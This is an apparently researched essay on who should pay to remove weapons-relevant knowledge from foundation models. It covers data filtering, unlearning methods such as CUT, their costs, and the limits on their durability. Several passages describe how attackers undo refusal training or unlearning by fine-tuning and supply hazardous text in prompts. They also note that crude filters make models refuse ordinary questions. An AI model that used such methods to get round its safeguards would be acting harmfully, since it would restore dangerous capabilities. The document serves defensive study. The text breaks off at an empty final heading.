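# Who should bear the cost of removing hazardous knowledge from foundation models

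## What is removed, who could remove it, and what bearing the cost means

Foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are AI models that a company trains on broad data and that other people then adapt to many tasks. Because the training data include much of the public web and many scientific texts, these models pick up some knowledge that could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. A company can keep that knowledge out of the model, try to remove it later, or leave it in and add safeguards. Each option has a cost, and the companies that build foundation models are often not the ones that turn them into products. Whether the builders or the adapters should bear the cost depends partly on what each of them controls and partly on what it means to bear a cost.

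### From training data to product

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a convenient example because the company documented most of the stages of its development. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model was trained on a text dataset of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI first filtered this text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters it had built for an earlier model. In pretraining, the model then learned to predict text and took in most of its knowledge, which required 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. In later training, OpenAI taught it to reason through problems, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse requests for content such as illicit advice. To test what an attacker could do, OpenAI also fine-tuned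 copies of the model (trained them further on a smaller set of data) to get the most dangerous biology and hacking performance it could. It concluded that even these copies stayed below its threshold for "High" capability.

Until the model's release, OpenAI made all the decisions, though it depended on others for chips and probably for some of the data. It then published the model's weights, the numbers that encode a trained model's abilities, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add safeguards to the copies now in circulation or revoke anyone's access, and that some adopters "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around its own hosted products.

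Suppose a software company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on laboratory records and sells it to research hospitals as an assistant. The company is now a downstream developer, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines as any actor that modifies a foundation model someone else developed. OpenAI is the upstream developer and the hospitals are the deployers. The software company chooses the fine-tuning data, the tools the assistant can use and any filter on its answers, while each hospital decides who may log in. Neither the company nor the hospitals can change what the model was pretrained on without the original documents and a second pretraining run of about the same size.

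Many foundation models run only on their developer's computers, and customers use them over the internet. Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning on its own machines and also publishes open-weight models, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a host can monitor use, maintain guardrails and cut off access even while customers train the model on their own data. A developer loses these controls when others fine-tune released weights on their own machines. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats hosted fine-tuning as joint production, in which the upstream firm supplies the base model and the computing, and the downstream firm supplies expertise and specialised data, such as legal records. The upstream firm also earns revenue from the computing.

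Actual supply chains are often more complicated than this. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, and another fine-tunes it on datasets that two hospitals assembled. The paper compares the result to a blended soup rather than a set of Lego bricks, because nobody can separate out what each party contributed. It adds that a downstream firm may be unable to reverse a choice made upstream, and that its only remedy is then to change suppliers. A firm that finds hazardous knowledge in a model it has licensed is in roughly that position.

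### What counts as hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge, in this debate, is knowledge in a model that would materially help someone cause mass harm. The fact that some viruses travel through the air doesn't qualify, because it is in textbooks and brings nobody closer to a weapon. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most capable models, describes the weapons risk as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the damage they could do. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that decline to help people get round rules, uses a more practical test, which is whether someone could take the knowledge from a helpful answer and do harm with it in a completely different context. A general method for defeating alarm systems meets that test, but advice on contesting one landlord's ban on pets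 does not. However, the study's categories also include forged documents and money laundering, so they cover more than mass harm.

Researchers can measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, tests for knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous material. One biology question concerns the difficulty of producing a genetic system for large viruses, a subject legitimate virologists study. A model that does badly on such questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too, but the score measures that knowledge only indirectly.

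Removing hazardous knowledge is difficult mainly because most of it also has good uses. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives several examples: verifying a software patch draws on the same foundations as writing an attack, and the physics behind medical radioisotopes is also the physics behind enriching weapons material. Anyone told to remove hazardous knowledge must therefore decide where to draw the line, and some chemists and security engineers will lose help with legitimate work as a result.

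How much removal harms other users depends on how easily the dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest. Thinking Machines conjectures that much dangerous biology depends on specific findings (protocols, reagents, conditions) that a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out for itself. If that is right, a developer can withhold those documents with little loss to other users. The company grants that a capable enough model might still infer what it never read. The conjecture also looks weaker for hacking, where the harmful skill is nearly the same as ordinary competence with code.

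### Not knowing, not telling, and not getting through

Knowledge differs from a disposition to misbehave. The European Commission code lists a model's capabilities, such as skill relevant to weapons, separately from its propensities, such as a tendency to deceive or to disregard the law. A model can hold a great deal of knowledge about virology and have no bad tendencies. The two may also need different treatment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept dangerous biology out of small language models by filtering the training data, whereas other teams who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so filtering out those documents removes the facts, while rudeness or eagerness to comply doesn't depend on precise facts.

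A model's knowledge is also different from its willingness to answer. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same research, points out that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses a question about bombs. Refusal training teaches a model to decline but leaves the knowledge in place. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this suppression. They reserve "removal" for erasing a capability so that nobody can draw it out by clever prompting or further training. Filtering the training data aims at removal in this sense, as does unlearning, which alters a finished model but may leave traces of the knowledge behind.

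Three AI systems might fail to answer the same dangerous virology question for different reasons. The first uses a model that never learned the answer, so its reply is vague or wrong. The second uses a model that learned the answer but refuses to give it, and anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusal away. The third uses a separate program that reads inputs and outputs and blocks the reply before the user sees it. That program doesn't change the model, and anyone running a private copy of the model can leave the program out.

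Some designs exploit the difference. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that gives hazardous answers only after a special marker and otherwise refuses. The host's software can insert this marker, which users cannot add through their messages. This lets vetted scientists keep a useful tool, provided the host keeps control of the marker. Even after removal, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers consider this a possible advantage for a hosted model, because the provider could open a restricted database only to trusted users.

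Only the firm that pretrains a model can leave documents out of its pretraining data. Anyone able to train the model can apply refusal training or unlearning, and whoever runs the service decides whether to use an external filter.

### Three ways of bearing a cost

"Bearing the cost" of removal can mean doing the work, paying for it, or being held responsible for the harm that remains. Each of these can fall to a different firm.

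In a hypothetical case, Firm A trains and hosts a foundation model, and spends $2 million on filtering its data and testing the result. A hundred software companies license the model, and A raises the price of each licence by $20,000. One licensee, Firm B, builds a chemistry assistant and sells it to Firm C, a contract laboratory. C is careless with account security, and an outsider gets in and uses the assistant to injure people. A court orders C to pay damages. A does the removal work, B and the other licensees pay for it, and C is liable for the harm.

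The party that first pays a cost does not always end up bearing it. B may add its $20,000 to the price of the assistant. But if the licensees could get an unfiltered model elsewhere at the old price, A might be unable to raise its fee and would have to absorb the $2 million. Contracts can shift the third burden too, as when a customer promises to cover its supplier's damages. Swedish rules on plastic packaging explicitly require municipalities to collect the waste and producers to reimburse them.

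The claim that upstream developers should bear the cost might mean that they should be ordered to filter, made to pay a charge, or held liable in court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for instance, maintains that recording a downstream firm as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control. This view concerns responsibility for harm, so someone could accept it and still think that customers should pay for the filtering through higher prices.

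### What there is to pay for

Removing hazardous knowledge takes labour and computing, though filtering, at least, can require little computing. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the main classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model did. Removal also requires expertise, which can be expensive: the WMDP questions and their accompanying data cost over $200,000 to make. A developer such as Anthropic, which has trained models from scratch on data cleared of weapons information, also has to pay for the trial runs.

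Lost usefulness is harder to see because it never appears on the developer's books. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the targeted material but removed over 8% of the training data. Its precision was 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Guards can also make a model less useful. Siddiqui and colleagues mention models that refuse harmless requests and external checks that slow every answer. Developers can preserve some usefulness by spending more, since sparing beneficial biomedical knowledge takes more technical effort than cutting broadly, as the European Commission code recognises. A developer that chooses a crude filter saves on engineering but leaves vaccine researchers with a less useful model.

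Somebody then has to check that the safeguard works. Under the same code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation period for most serious risks, and evaluators should have a doctorate or comparable experience and an adequate computing budget. Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines ran its own tests and a fine-tuning study like OpenAI's, and also brought in four outside organisations. A downstream firm that substantially alters a model may have to repeat some of these checks.

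The last cost is the harm that happens anyway. It may be the largest cost, and it is the one we know least about. It counts even in years when nothing goes wrong, as the probability of harm multiplied by the loss, and for mass harm both numbers are very uncertain. Early in 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is so hard to prove that a particular modification caused the harm.

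### Harm to strangers

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) sorts the participants in an AI supply chain into six roles, from infrastructure to users and consumers. If someone uses a model to help poison a commuter, the commuter has none of these roles. She has bought nothing from anyone in the chain and has no contract to enforce. Economists call a loss like hers an external cost because it falls outside the bargain between buyer and seller.

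If the app that summarises doctors' visits garbles a prescription, the hospital has an angry patient and a reason to pay more for a better app. A buyer has no such reason to pay for removing hazardous knowledge, because the harm falls mostly on outsiders. If Firm A's $2 million of filtering lowers the expected harm to outsiders by $10 million, the filtering is plainly worth doing. But Firm B, asked to contribute its $20,000, gets almost none of that benefit and perhaps a slightly worse chemistry assistant, so it will prefer a cheaper unfiltered model if one is for sale. The people who would benefit can't offer to pay instead, because they don't know who they are until the harm is done.

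This incentive is weak but not zero. Firms fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and *Beyond Data Filtering* notes that leading developers increasingly filter their training data. But there is no particular reason to expect how much they filter to match what the strangers would have wanted.

### Upstream, downstream or shared

The argument for putting the burden upstream is largely that it is more efficient. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that addressing some risks, such as the output of prohibited content, once in the model is more reliable than having every downstream firm build its own overlapping safeguard. The number of downstream firms can be large, and Williams and colleagues report that one Microsoft service offering modifiable OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. They also regard upstream developers as generally well resourced. However,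 an upstream developer cannot foresee every modification, and it may forbid harmless ones if it is held responsible for all of them.

Some would place the cost on downstream developers. They argue that a firm that fine-tunes a model on new data may create the danger, that it knows its customers, and that a rule aimed at it lets a regulator intervene directly. But many downstream developers are small, have only partial information about the model they are changing, and can weaken a safeguard without noticing.

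Most writers take a position somewhere in between. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects that placing the full burden on any one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Williams and colleagues would place duties on upstream developers, issue voluntary guidance to both sides, and hold targeted downstream duties in reserve. It is easy to agree that the burden should be shared because that leaves open how to divide it. For removal in the strict sense, however, control is uneven because only the upstream developer chooses the pretraining data. This is a strong reason for that developer to do the filtering, but a much weaker reason for it to pay the full cost.

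## Filtering training data before a model is built

The burden that a duty to filter would place on an upstream developer depends on what filtering costs and how much danger it removes. Much of the public evidence on both comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Few researchers outside the large companies can afford to train language models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did so with and without certain biology documents in the training data, and they published their costs.

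### Finding the documents

To decide what to remove, the team first borrowed a definition from the WMDP project, whose experts had collected 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to dangerous biology and another 66,360 on biology in general. The team used about 15,000 of the sensitive papers to build a keyword list. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from each paper, then checked in a second pass whether each term related to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the sensitive papers, which left 6,178 terms.

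A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two. About 92% of the 410 million documents in the main training set needed no further check. The search was very cheap because looking up words needs no AI chips. The list is broad and includes not only "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly". *Beyond Data Filtering* cites this crude filter for its many false alarms.

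To reduce those errors, the team used a classifier, a small language model trained to sort text into two groups, to recheck the flagged documents. It was trained on 198,184 documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but dangerous facts can also appear in lectures or news stories, so the team had another model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. The classifier scored each passage from 0 to 1, and the filter removed any document with a passage scoring above 0.0105. This low threshold removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training, while a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%.

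### What the filtered models did not learn

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and trained on 550 billion tokens. Of these, 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a phase called annealing, contained more science and more examples of following instructions. One model trained on all the data, while the others trained on documents that had passed either the keyword list alone or both the list and the classifier. The team repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount. In some versions, the team also replaced removed documents with biology texts that the classifier had cleared. Differences in the scores therefore can't be due to some models training on less text.

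The biology test used the WMDP questions, which have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without being shown the question, and kept 868. In a separate version of the test, they did not show the model the options and checked which of the four answers it rated most probable. The general tests covered school and professional subjects, physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning.

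| Filter in main training | Filter in annealing | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

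The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. Even the best of them still scored 9 points above chance when the options were shown, half the unfiltered model's lead of 18. Some of that remaining lead is probably skill at multiple-choice tests and some may be real knowledge, but the scores don't show how much comes from each.

The general scores barely moved. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it does not show that filtering makes models better. On the test of school and professional subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.92% and the model filtered by keywords throughout scored 43.21%. Adding the classifier in annealing brought the score back to 44.82%, recovering most of the loss from the cruder keyword filter.

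### The bill

O'Brien and colleagues based their estimate of 0.83% of training computation on their most compute-intensive filter. That filter ran on 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 per chip-hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. At the March price, the run would cost about $6,800. A firm renting chips on demand would usually pay more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) reports a range of about $2 to $12 per chip-hour and one estimate of the median at $3.39. At that median, the run would cost about $9,800.

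Training one model took 15,632 chip-hours, or about $36,700 at the contract price. Filtering therefore cost about 18% as much as training in rent, far more than 0.83%. The smaller figure counts arithmetic operations, so "under 1%" shouldn't be read as a share of the bill. Chips are rented by the hour, including hours when they are mostly idle, and during filtering they averaged less than a twentieth of the arithmetic rate they reached in training. A company that filtered regularly could probably close much of the gap between the two percentages.

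The WMDP questions and datasets cost $200,000 or more, roughly thirty times the rent for the filtering run. Only part of that spending was for biology, because WMDP also covers chemistry and hacking. Still, the filter depended on experts' judgments about which papers were sensitive. *Deep Ignorance* used those judgments for free, and other developers can use them too. Defining hazardous biology therefore needs to be paid for only once, for instance by a government or a group of companies, even if each developer runs its own filter.

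The share of computing also falls as models grow. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that training took about 8.32 operations for each parameter and each token:

8.32 × 6.86 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP

Filtering took 2.62 × 10^20 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). About 70% of this went to building the filter, mainly to having Llama models label and rewrite documents. The other 30% went to running it, and that part grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model. If a developer used the same filter and text for a model ten times as large, filtering would need about 0.08% of the training computation. If the text also grew tenfold, the share would be about 0.03%.

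O'Brien and colleagues say only that the share may fall for larger models, and the calculation assumes that a big developer would be satisfied with a small classifier. A better one can cost far more, and the extra spending doesn't reliably make the model safer. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six kinds of filter at Anthropic for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate on their test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models, but was too expensive to run over all the training data. A much smaller model was nearly as accurate (0.94 against 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect), so they used that. When they added the Sonnet filter as a second check, the resulting models answered dangerous questions slightly better than models trained without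 filtering. They guessed that this was because real web documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to compare the filters.

### Before or after

At the prices above, filtering the data before training adds about $6,800 to a $36,700 run. If the developer decides to remove the same documents only after training, it has to pay for both the filter and a second full run. That adds about $43,500, more than six times as much.

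The absolute sums are larger for commercial models. The 2.1 million H100-hours used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.9 million at the same rate. OpenAI has not said how long its filters ran, but if its data came to 10 trillion tokens and a filter like EleutherAI's processed them at the same slow pace, filtering would take about 52,000 chip-hours, or $123,000. Filtering the same data after release would require that $123,000, nearly $5 million more to retrain the model, and a repeat of the later training in reasoning, tool use and refusals.

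The cost of filtering therefore depends heavily on when it is demanded. A customer or regulator that asks for hazardous knowledge to be filtered out of a finished model is asking the developer to train a new one. A rule that requires filtering can be cheap to follow if it reaches the developer before pretraining, but very expensive if it arrives a month after release.

Adding knowledge to a model is much cheaper than removing it. A developer that wants both a clean model and a version for registered biologists would therefore spend less by pretraining on filtered data and then training one copy further on the withheld papers.

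Two newer methods also have to start before the model exists, so the work stays with the upstream developer. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a technique, meant for cases where the labels are unreliable, that assigns hazardous subjects to a reserved set of parameters during training, which the developer can then erase. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it gave a better trade-off between knowledge lost and knowledge kept than filtering did. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. To reach an unfiltered model's performance on medical text, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training as one trained with filtering alone.

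### How long the ignorance lasts

Someone with a copy of a filtered model can try to teach it what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the sensitive WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the parameters) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training, which include forms of unlearning.

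Another result may matter more to downstream developers. The team also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, to imitate the harmless adaptation that companies routinely do. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, whereas the protections added after training quickly wore off. If that holds for commercial models, a company can adapt a filtered model to its business without accidentally restoring the dangerous knowledge, and it has less to check afterwards.

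Filtering gives less protection against a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Even at $12 an hour per chip, the top of Narahari's range for the older H100, that comes to about $400. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, because an attacker must work out which documents to collect, and assembling a good collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars in expert time. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to the damage it could do.

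Adding false information didn't help either. The team trained some models on papers altered to include many mistakes about dangerous biology, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. These models often did better on the hazardous questions afterwards, possibly because they had learned more about biology in general.

### When the dangerous text comes from outside

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but the model can still get hazardous information from a document a user pastes in or, in many AI products, from a web search. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of sensitive papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. An extra safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstract this way.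 But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues thought this weakness had limited importance, because a person who could give a model the right document could also read it. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, lead author Kyle O'Brien (2026) now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering". He knows how to program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has the papers could gain a lot from a capable model that helps apply them. He now considers filtering insufficient on its own for models that anyone can download.

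His argument seems right, and it affects the cost of safety as well as the amount. If filtering only works alongside monitoring, access controls or safeguards inside the model, its cost is just one part of the cost of protection, and whoever runs the model bears some of the rest. A hospital or software company that connects a filtered model to a search tool gives the model a way to reach hazardous information that the developer's filter can't block.

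### Useful biology

Filtering is harder to accept because it can make models less useful to legitimate users. The small *Deep Ignorance* models showed little loss, but other studies find some on harmless topics close to the hazardous ones. Chen and colleagues report that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to harmless chemistry and biology. With the threshold they eventually chose, they saw no significant drop on any harmless test.

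Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to limit this damage by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A long article on farming may contain two sentences about a disease, and a document-level filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford trained models to know as little medicine as possible while keeping other subjects, including biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced biology knowledge less than removing documents did. Removing tokens still lowered biology scores slightly, but it did not affect scores in other sciences or the humanities.

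The choice of filtering method can also affect later safety training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed did not learn the distinction well, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. One model trained with only tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. A crude filter can therefore make refusal training harder for whoever does it, even if the filter itself was cheap.

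### What companies say they filter

O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that large companies have the resources for this kind of work but hide the details of their training data for competitive and copyright reasons. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss-120b is a partial exception.

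Disclosures from late 2026 vary widely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but defers filters for specific harms to future models. A company can therefore truthfully report that it filters its data for safety without having filtered out any weapons knowledge, so a rule that required only "filtering" would be easy to satisfy.

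Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, went further with hacking. It removed cyber-related data from the training text for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, and from the exercises used in later training, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but still did better than the previous Kimi model. O'Brien calls the results pretty weak, which seems fair. They fit the suspicion that hacking skill is difficult to separate from ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

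Developers of biological models can more easily decide what to filter out, because a genome comes labeled with the organism it belongs to. Web text has no such label, so filtering it takes a classifier and a good deal of judgment. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the preferred safeguard for biological models. Evo 2, which learns from DNA, was trained without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and ESM3-open, which learns from proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

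### From small models to large ones

There is some evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered out tokens, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered out documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. With both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. This is encouraging for the companies that would have to pay for filtering, because the share of computing that filtering takes should fall over the same range.

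But their largest model was tiny by commercial standards, and they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they couldn't afford models big enough to show dangerous abilities. They also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining compute, to recover what filtering had removed. A larger model learns more from each example, so it may also learn more from the few hazardous documents a filter misses.

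The *Deep Ignorance* models have similar limits. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard version of the biology test, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove, or much advanced biology for legitimate users to lose. The models weren't trained as assistants, and the tests measured factual knowledge, whereas a real attacker would want help with a long project. Chen and colleagues used what they call a medium-sized model, but without filtering it too scored only slightly above chance on the hazardous questions. Filtering lowered its score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of its margin over chance. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

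A frontier model might fill the gaps left by filtering by reasoning from the chemistry and biology it was allowed to learn. Tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't show much about this, because a model that size isn't good enough at reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats filtering as promising, especially for broad areas of knowledge, but notes that how training data gives rise to a model's abilities is still poorly understood. O'Brien also mentions negative results from OpenAI that he finds hard to reconcile with his own and Anthropic's. A convincing answer would require two frontier-scale models that differ only in the filter, and someone would have to pay for the second pretraining run.

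## Removing knowledge from a finished model

A developer that finds hazardous knowledge in a trained model could filter the data and train again, but that means paying for a second pretraining run. Unlearning is cheaper. The developer changes some of the model's parameters so that it does badly on the hazardous subject and about as well as before on everything else. One attempt costs very little, but it is much harder to show that the knowledge is gone and will stay gone once customers modify the model.

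### How one method works

*The WMDP Benchmark* published an unlearning method, CUT, along with its questions. Later studies often test a revised version called RMU. CUT uses two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. The forget set covers the hazardous subject. For biology, it contains scientific papers that the experts had used to write their questions, and for hacking, it contains passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set contains Wikipedia articles, which represent everything the model should still know.

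When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. CUT keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to make L as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average over forget texts x of ‖M_new(x) − (M_old(x) + c·h)‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts x of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖²

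M_old(x) and M_new(x) are the two copies' activations at one chosen layer. The direction h points from expertise towards ignorance. To find it, the team gave the original model one prompt describing it as a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism and another describing it as an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The number c sets how far to push the activations along h. L_forget is small when hazardous text produces novice-like activations, and L_retain is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before.

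If the weight α is too low, the model loses abilities it should keep, and if it is too high, the hazardous knowledge stays. The team chose 5,000 for Zephyr-7B (7 billion parameters) and 7 for Yi-34B (34 billion), so a firm can't simply copy the setting from one model to another. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, the two models scored as follows.

| Test (% correct) | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
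|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| General knowledge, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

The general score is an average and changed only a little, but the damage was concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous ones. Both models scored close to chance on ordinary virology. One likely reason is that Wikipedia articles contain little to show the method which parts of virology to keep. The team had also collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but CUT worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because similar text tended to teach the model the removed material again. The team did not remove chemistry knowledge because it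 wasn't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

### Who could run it

CUT requires access to the model's weights and activations, but not the original training data. The developer has this access, and so does any firm that has downloaded an open-weight model. A firm that only sends prompts to a hosted model would have to ask the host to run CUT. *The WMDP Benchmark* suggests that hosts run unlearning after a customer fine-tunes a model and before anyone uses it, which would also remove hazardous knowledge the customer had added.

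### Deleting documents and deleting abilities

A request to make a model forget something can mean two different things. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular documents. Ideally, this produces the model that the developer would have got by training on everything else. That model may still reproduce information that was in the deleted documents, because other documents contained it too. The paper reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set (the examples supplied for removal) is only a sample.

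Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, make much the same distinction but swap the terms. They would reserve "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified set of data, with success judged against a retrained model. They class lower scores on the WMDP questions as suppression of a capability.

The confusion could matter in a contract, because a supplier that promises to "unlearn" 500 virology papers could do exactly that and still deliver a model with almost as much dangerous virology knowledge as before. The customer wants the hazardous ability removed, and there may be no complete list of the documents that produced it.

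### Working it out again

Even if a developer erased every dangerous fact in the forget set, a capable model might still infer those facts, as it might after filtering. It could draw on the general chemistry, biology and programming that the retain set protects. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model that has lost one way of making a harmful substance might suggest another that starts from different materials.

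Barez and colleagues offer an argument rather than experimental evidence. Most unlearning studies, like the filtering studies, can't test that argument because they use models too weak at reasoning. The concern is probably more serious now than in 2025, because the best models reason far better.

### Relearning

The more common failure is that the knowledge was never removed. The WMDP team's unlearned version of Yi-34B did withstand an automated attack in 2024, producing only gibberish after 2,500 steps, while the original model broke in under 50. But further training on hacking text restored the hacking scores, and the team said that CUT did not protect models whose weights are public. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that later researchers restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples.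 They concluded that unlearning was about as easy to undo as refusal training.

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain this. The researchers trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started with random parameters and was trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model had evidently kept something useful in its parameters that its outputs did not reveal.

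This result suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues unlearn the knowledge, partly scramble the model's parameters with random noise, and then train the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. Adding more noise makes the removal harder to undo, but repairing the model then takes more computing. At the strongest setting, removal held up as well as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing. For EleutherAI's $36,700 training run, that would cost roughly $22,000 to $29,000.

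Those percentages come from very small models and artificial tasks. On the WMDP questions, with a 2-billion-parameter model and much less retraining, the method slowed relearning but lowered the model's general-knowledge score by nearly 5 points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. To cut running costs, developers often train smaller models to imitate larger ones. A developer that already plans to do this can unlearn first for little extra money, but a downstream firm without such a plan would have to pay most of the cost of a new model.

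### What compression does

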